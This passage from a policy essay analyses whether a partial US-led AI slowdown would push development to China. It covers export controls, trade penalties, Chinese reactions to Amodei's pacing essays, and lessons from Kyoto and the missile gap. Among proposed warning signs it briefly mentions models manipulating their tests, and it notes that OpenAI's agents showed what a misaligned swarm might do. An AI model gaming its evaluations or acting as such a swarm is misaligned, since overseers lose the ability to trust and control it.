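Withholding chips reduces leakage even if the outsider never joins, because engineers who move there have few chips to work with. The coalition can also offer benefits to the engineers themselves. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful research to make them less likely to help other countries build weapons. A fund for idle AI researchers could serve the same purpose.

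A benefit reserved for members gives outsiders little reason to join if one member sells it to them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end AI chips to China if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). A state that can buy chips on those terms doesn't need to accept limits on AI to get them. Members of a future coalition would face the same temptation to sell, with billions of dollars at stake.

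The outsider may also turn the benefit down. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* says China's internet regulator repeatedly told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips, and FDD reports that Beijing planned to limit purchases even of some chips that Washington had approved. A government that wants its own chip industry may not want to depend on a supply that others can cut off. A smaller state with no prospect of making advanced chips would probably find the offer more attractive.

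Access to models is cheaper to provide, but it lets the recipient distil them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions the possibility of giving China the previous generation of American models, which would reveal less about the newest ones.

Some proposals would tie the benefit an outsider receives to its own progress. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests matching the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself and capping how many it can buy. This is meant to keep the American advantage steady, whereas earlier controls tried to maximize it. The approach might provoke China less than a complete ban, but it would still aim to keep China behind, and it would reward China for making better chips but not for slowing its AI development.

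### Trade penalties

Trade penalties like those in the Montreal Protocol cut what an outsider can earn from AI development that has moved there and make joining the agreement more attractive. They are much less useful against an outsider that can retaliate.

The 2025 Busan truce between Trump and Xi shows how a trade fight with China can end. By Trump's account, reported in The Express Tribune, China deferred its export controls on five rare earth metals, and the United States cut its overall tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent. Both countries also suspended new controls on technology exports. A coalition that used general trade penalties might therefore end up bargaining away chip controls, which are one of the main defences against leakage and more useful than the penalties.

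If the United States and China were both members, penalties against a third state would be much stronger. That state could lose its two most important sources of AI technology and two of its largest customers, and it would have little to withhold in return. The threat would be weaker if either power wanted to protect the state as an ally.

### Threats against a dangerous project

If controls and sanctions failed, the coalition in MIRI's proposal would disrupt an outside project directly. A credible threat to do so could alone reduce leakage, because investors would be reluctant to build a data centre that the two strongest military powers might disable, and a government might not want to host one.

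The threat is less credible against a state with nuclear weapons, and most dangerous if someone misjudges a project's purpose. The draft treaty treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. If members applied this to outsiders, a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would count as such an attempt. The draft's process for settling disputes is meant partly to avoid unnecessary action, but it is for parties, and an outsider may have no reason to trust it. A state that feared an attack might also hide its project or hurry to finish it.

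Outsiders can make threats too. In one scenario from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the United States will use it to reach superintelligence, and threatens war unless American development stops. To avoid a possible nuclear war, the two governments make a mostly one-way agreement, in which China checks that American development is moving slowly. This scenario ends peacefully because the United States gives in. If the United States had doubted that China would attack, the threat could have led to war.

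### China's response

Amodei's first essay on pacing asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and the rental of computing power abroad. Two days later, China's commerce ministry treated this essay by a company's chief executive as if it were American policy, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

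Three Chinese researchers explained their objections in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, complained that Amodei wants to slow China down and widen the American lead while admitting that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. They may well believe this, but the paper would hardly have printed the opposite view, so their agreement with the ministry isn't independent evidence.

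In his interview with Leicht, Scott Singer says he thinks the foreign ministry dismissed pacing as fearmongering partly out of fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. An American who met Communist Party advisers and heads of AI laboratories in Beijing describes a similar suspicion in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). When the American mentioned that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

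The column nevertheless says that many of these officials, while complaining about export controls, understood that a dangerous AI from either country would threaten both. It argues that the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved nothing because the United States had no leverage, and that the United States has leverage now. This is one visitor's impression, but later events are consistent with it. China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel in September while the export controls were still in force, though the talks have not yet produced any restraint.

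A simulation points to the same mixture of resistance and possible bargains. *GPS-Bench* (2026) simulated 13 actors, including governments, AI companies and chipmakers, and based each on its documented positions. When the actors could choose their partners, none of the 77 coalitions they formed included both American and Chinese sides. When the rules required each actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Some of these exchanged computing power for safety measures, but none traded the most advanced technology. Actors built from past positions will tend to repeat them, so the results are better evidence of where negotiations would start than of where they could lead.

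### Offering more than second place

Salib and Goldstein (2026) claim in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They therefore argue that the United States should be prepared to threaten what they call "throttling" to get a deal that slows both countries. Chips are the most obvious thing to throttle, because China's shortage of them already holds its companies back, though Washington could also restrict trade more widely.

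An example with invented numbers shows why the United States needs both the threat and acceptable terms. Suppose staying out of a deal is worth 50 to China if it can buy chips freely and 30 if the United States restricts its access. A deal that fixes China in second place is worth 25, and a more equal deal is worth 40. China would reject both deals if it could buy chips freely. With restricted access, it would accept the more equal deal but still reject second place. If the threat made China's leaders distrust any American offer, and that lowered the value of the more equal deal to 25, they would reject that deal too.

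Pressure on China can therefore reduce leakage and still make a wider agreement less likely. Making the pressure conditional would help, because China would then gain something by joining. Amodei's plan does not clearly do this, since he wants to keep the export controls while coordinating on safety. Controls that stay in place whatever China does slow its progress but give it no reason to sign. In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described two options for Washington, bargaining with China over the controls or enforcing them strictly, and called a middle path more likely. A conditional threat needs some bargaining and some enforcement, because China must believe that Washington will enforce the controls if China refuses and relax them if it agrees.

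Relaxing them by offering extra chips as a reward would make the agreement harder to enforce. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if the leader halts, and deterring the follower from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Supplying the chips only to monitored data centres, as MIRI proposes, would be safer, but China might then see the reward as another form of American control.

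### A pact that needs no trust

Shlomit Wagman of the Harvard Kennedy School used to head Israel's authority against money laundering. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would leave the general speed of development out of the negotiations and have the two countries agree on when to brake. They would choose early warning signs, such as:

- AI systems doing much more AI research on their own;
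- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests;
- a sharp rise in skills that could help with biological or cyber attacks;
- unusual growth in the use of computing power.

If the evidence showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards were improving, the countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development before anyone reached it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but thinks it is enough to make cheating so likely to be discovered, and its consequences so serious, that each government does better by complying. The two governments wouldn't have to agree about privacy, censorship or military AI, because neither benefits from losing control of its own systems.

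This kind of clause tightens the limits when danger rises, unlike the trigger in the example, which loosens them when a rival gets close. Since nobody has to slow down until the warning signs appear, there is no leakage before then. If each country had to slow down only when its own systems showed the signs, the United States would probably have to do so first, and China could continue until it reached the same point. That would meet Salib's condition, because China would not have to stay in second place, but the United States would lose much of its lead. If both had to slow down as soon as either saw the signs, the United States would keep its lead, but China would have more reason to refuse.

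Wagman's pact would also give each government a reason to hide warning signs in its own models, so inspectors would need access to the companies' unreleased systems. China has not offered that access, and even OpenAI's chosen evaluators have it only within narrow limits.

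## How leakage claims are used against restraint

American politicians who reject a slowdown usually argue that China would gain from it. In the days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, on 12 September 2026, the president, the Treasury secretary and the speaker of the House each made a version of this argument. Few of them meant leakage in the strict sense, the extra development abroad that restraint at home causes. They mostly meant catch-up, in which China carries on as before and closes the gap, or that it would be terrible if China won.

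### September 2026

On 13 September a reporter in Ireland asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press report by Superville and Tang (2026), *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks.

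The next day he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world, as AFP reported in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He also blamed a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said only helped China, according to Weiss's *Trump* (2026), an article for the conservative site RedState. If the danger is a hoax, a slowdown would reduce no risk and would be a waste even if China joined it, so the argument about China matters only to people who think at least some of the danger is real.

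House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," as quoted in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Others broadened the claim when they repeated it. Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, summarised it as a warning about what would happen if the government began to regulate AI at all. But Johnson supports independent auditors and more transparency, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

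Johnson also told reporters that companies could regulate themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should." David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, likewise replied to the AI leaders that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But a voluntary slowdown would reduce the United States' lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length. It would probably also leak more, because engineers and customers could move to any American company that hadn't joined, whereas a law would bind all American companies. Fear of China therefore can't explain why Johnson would accept a voluntary slowdown but reject a compulsory one. He seems to object mainly to the government giving the order.

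In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him as saying in early September that if China pulled away "nothing else would matter". Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that he was nonetheless open to discussing shared risks with China. The dialogue he described in November covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). His position is consistent, since he accepts cooperation on safety that does not reduce the US lead.

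The press critics worried about a different loss. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win in AI either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, because it requires tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which is impossible once others have downloaded it. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

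Strict release rules could reduce American companies' influence in countries that want free models. But downloads measure how widely people use a model, not how capable or dangerous it is. If a company in Kenya builds its product on Qwen instead of an American model, that doesn't necessarily speed up frontier development in China.

### The warnings in California

In 2024 opponents of California's SB 1047 made the same argument about state borders. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.

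Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that it applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were. A company could avoid the bill's rules only by giving up its Californian customers, which few would do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

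A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. This is weak evidence against the earlier warnings, because SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have. Wiener's reply is more useful for a partial agreement. Companies gain little by moving if the rule applies to everyone who sells in the coalition's market, but the coalition can't impose such a rule on a developer that doesn't need its customers.

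### Amodei in January and September

In January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", although he already considered AI an existential risk. He argued that if all the companies in democratic countries slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because AI was too valuable to them and nobody had a way to make them stop. He thought democracies could slow down only slightly, by using export controls to hold authoritarian states back for a few years and taking some of that time to build AI more carefully.

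Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, compares this position with the September essay and calls the change a reversal. In September, Amodei proposed a coalition of companies from democratic countries, without China. He had dismissed restraint by that same coalition in January.

His view of China had hardly changed. He still wanted export controls and still warned that failing to build AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down as well, according to a Reuters report cited in the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

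His view of the danger at home had changed. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He also thought researchers could now learn a great deal from the models they had.

The January argument was that slowing was untenable because China would keep going. That follows only if the democracies would have to slow down by more than their lead, or if no reduction in risk could justify a shorter slowdown. By September, Amodei thought the risk was large enough to justify giving up some of the lead. He could therefore still believe that China would keep going but consider a slowdown tenable, as long as it was shorter than the lead.

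The reversal is also smaller than it looks. In January he rejected a stop or a substantial slowdown, and in September he still didn't want companies to halt training. Puel notes that Anthropic's first unilateral commitments were modest.

### One premise, many conclusions

People who agree that China would carry on if the United States slowed down alone disagree about what should follow.

| Who | What they want |
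|---|---|
| Johnson | No moratorium, but outside auditors |
| Trump | Continued support for data centres |
| Bessent | More American open-source models |
| Amodei | A slowdown within the lead, with tight export controls |
| MIRI | A halt that extends to every country |
| Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic | A mutual slowdown with China |

Coxon agrees with Johnson that the Chinese are competitors, but fears that the United States would otherwise be "running the same race with China, which could be equally dangerous", as Superville and Tang report. Which of these policies is best depends on how dangerous AI is and on whether Washington can change what Beijing does, so agreeing that China is a competitor isn't enough to choose among them.

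Sometimes the premise weakens the argument against restraint. Bessent told Congress on 15 September that Chinese companies distil closed American models, and that the United States therefore needs more open-source AI (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). If Chinese companies depend heavily on this copying, an American slowdown would eventually slow them too. New open American models might win back customers, but they would also give Chinese developers better models to study and build on for free.

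In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (January 2025), McBride and Thierer use the leakage argument against treaties of any kind. They write that if the United States accepted new limits, other nations would "either catch up or potentially even race ahead". Getting China to sign wouldn't reassure them, because they expect authoritarian governments to cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. They also think that inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, and that no government is likely to grant this to its rivals.

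MIRI therefore shares these two critics' fear but draws the opposite conclusion, that the agreement should be extended until nobody is outside it. McBride and Thierer think a worldwide treaty would still be partial in practice, since only honest states would keep to it. Their objection is about verification, and it would be much weaker if inspectors could check a limit on computing power without seeing the models.

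### How Chinese commentators read both sides

Several Chinese commentators think the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse have the same goal. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert quoted by Qi, thinks officials want to preserve American dominance directly, while companies talk about slowing down to stop Chinese competitors from catching up. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," Ma said. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, calls the risk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments haven't given them an overwhelming lead.

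These comments appeared in a state-run newspaper and match the foreign ministry's dismissal of pacing as fearmongering, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese experts think in private. But they have some basis, since Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead and Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

Ma's prediction that no company would really slow down was slightly wrong. In November Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, though Lifland estimates this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

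Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy for international trade, told Qi that Americans assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others. When American leaders justify every policy, including restraint, by the need to beat China, they make it harder for Beijing to believe that an offer to slow down together is sincere. If the Chinese government suspects a trick, it is more likely to keep going, as the Americans predicted.

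### Carbon policy

The American debate about climate treaties shows how a leakage claim can be partly right and still lead to a poor decision. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution 95 to 0. The senators opposed any protocol that set new emission limits for developed countries without also setting them for developing countries over the same period, and warned of lost jobs and trade disadvantages.

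President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The senators were right that a treaty without limits for China would leave much of the world's emissions uncovered, since China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006. But most of the growth in China's emissions can't have been leakage from American restraint under Kyoto, because the United States had stayed out and Chinese industry was expanding anyway. Forecasts of leakage under the protocol mostly centred on about 11 per cent, so they gave little reason to think that joining would have raised world emissions.

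The senators had asked for a wider treaty, but the result was that the United States had no binding limits for many years. When almost every country finally made a pledge under the Paris Agreement in 2015, the pledges were much looser than the commitments the Senate had demanded. People who reject a partial AI agreement because they want a universal one run the same risk, even if they are sincere.

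Companies have also used the threat of relocation to obtain money. The European Union gave free emission allowances to industries it considered likely to move abroad, based on how much carbon they emitted and how much they traded. For *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (2014), Martin, Muûls and colleagues interviewed managers at 761 manufacturing companies in six European countries to find out how likely each actually was to cut jobs or leave.

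They concluded that the rules substantially overcompensated companies for the risk. Many companies received allowances although they were unlikely to move. By giving the same total to the companies most likely to leave, governments could have reduced expected job losses by more than half. Managers can misjudge what they would do, but they had more reason to exaggerate the risk of leaving than to understate it.

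The study found some companies at serious risk of relocating, but it suggests that governments should ask which activities could move before they make concessions to a whole industry. In AI, engineers can move much more easily than data centres, and a company can rent out its chips without moving them. A government worried about leakage could pay to keep the engineers and restrict chip rentals instead of dropping the slowdown.

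### The missile gap

Fear that a rival is ahead can also rest on a mistake. In the late 1950s, a false belief in a "missile gap" spread among Americans. Vagle compares that episode to present fears about Chinese AI.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles, predicted a much larger Soviet missile force than the CIA did. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, accused the Eisenhower administration of underestimating the danger, and John F. Kennedy made the alleged missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 flights. But the flights had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he didn't want to reveal them, so he couldn't easily prove his critics wrong.

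Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961. By then President Kennedy had already sped up American missile programmes. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Both sides had reasons to make Soviet progress look greater than it was. The Air Force wanted funds, and Khrushchev wanted to look strong. Both sides now have similar reasons to overstate Chinese progress in AI. American companies that want tighter export controls and officials who want fewer rules have a reason to stress how close China is. Chinese companies want customers, and Chinese state media want to show success. Qi cites a Stanford figure that puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. By contrast, CAISI's tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

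Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the test took place in August 1949. Zhipu's apparently rapid progress in cyberattack capabilities this year may be a sign that a rival is again advancing faster than expected. The false alarm over the missile gap is therefore a reason to check such warnings, but not to dismiss them.

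The comparison has another limit. The missile gap was an error about how many weapons the Soviet Union had, which could be corrected by counting them from a satellite. Claims about how China would respond to an American slowdown are predictions, and nobody can observe the response until a slowdown happens.

### Four questions for a leakage claim

Anyone who claims that leakage would make an agreement dangerous should be able to say how much more development would move than without the agreement, who it would move to, and how much riskier it would be there. Two of the statements above omit most of this.

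| Question | Johnson: a moratorium would "lose our edge to China" | McBride and Thierer: others would "catch up or potentially even race ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| How much moves? | No amount; losing an edge could be pure catch-up | No amount; racing ahead might involve leakage |
| Compared with what? | Apparently today's lead | The United States without new limits |
| To whom? | China | "Other nations", with China and Russia as the main examples |
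| How much riskier? | No estimate; he cites national security | No estimate; they fear authoritarian power and doubt some of the dangers of AI |

Whether Johnson's claim is true depends on the length of the moratorium, which he did not specify. The best public Chinese models are about seven or eight months behind, so a three-month moratorium would probably leave the United States ahead, while a one-year moratorium would lose the lead unless China slowed down too. Even a moratorium that lost the lead would raise total risk only if a Chinese lead added more danger than the extra time removed.

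McBride and Thierer make a stronger prediction than Johnson, because a rival that continues at its old speed can catch up but will need longer to race ahead. China would have to race ahead with about a ninth of America's computing power, by Parrack's estimate, and with fewer new American models to copy. This is possible if American limits last long enough. Russia has no developer near the frontier, so it would be a poor destination for leaked development. McBride and Thierer describe harm to American national security, which a treaty could cause while also making a catastrophe less likely.

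### The best case against a slowdown

The opponents have a stronger case than either quotation suggests, and it doesn't depend on leakage. Suppose Congress orders American companies to stop frontier development for six months. Chinese companies would benefit even if they didn't speed up. They could keep learning from the American models already on sale, and they may be able to rent chips abroad that American companies no longer use. The American companies would lose the help of the better models they would have built, which matters more now that AI does much of the research. Nobody outside China can see how carefully the Chinese companies test their systems, and no agreement requires them to show anyone.

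The pause might also last longer than Congress intended. In the invented example used earlier, the risk was 20 per cent with no agreement, 14 per cent with a six-month slowdown and 32 per cent with a twelve-month one, because by then the outsider would have finished first. If r is the chance that a six-month pause drags on for a year, the expected risk is

14(1 − r) + 32r per cent

This is more than 20 per cent when r is above one-third. Such a delay is plausible. An official who ended the pause shortly before a disaster would get the blame, whereas the danger from a shrinking lead would be much harder to see. But companies losing billions of dollars would press hard to resume on time.

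This is a serious argument against a long or open-ended halt by the United States alone. It would be much weaker if a law ended the pause automatically or if the agreement included China. It also depends on the example's assumption that an outsider's system would carry 20 percentage points more risk than an American one built at the same time. If the two were equally dangerous, even the twelve-month pause would reduce the risk from 20 to 12 per cent, because it would delay the first dangerous system by eight months.
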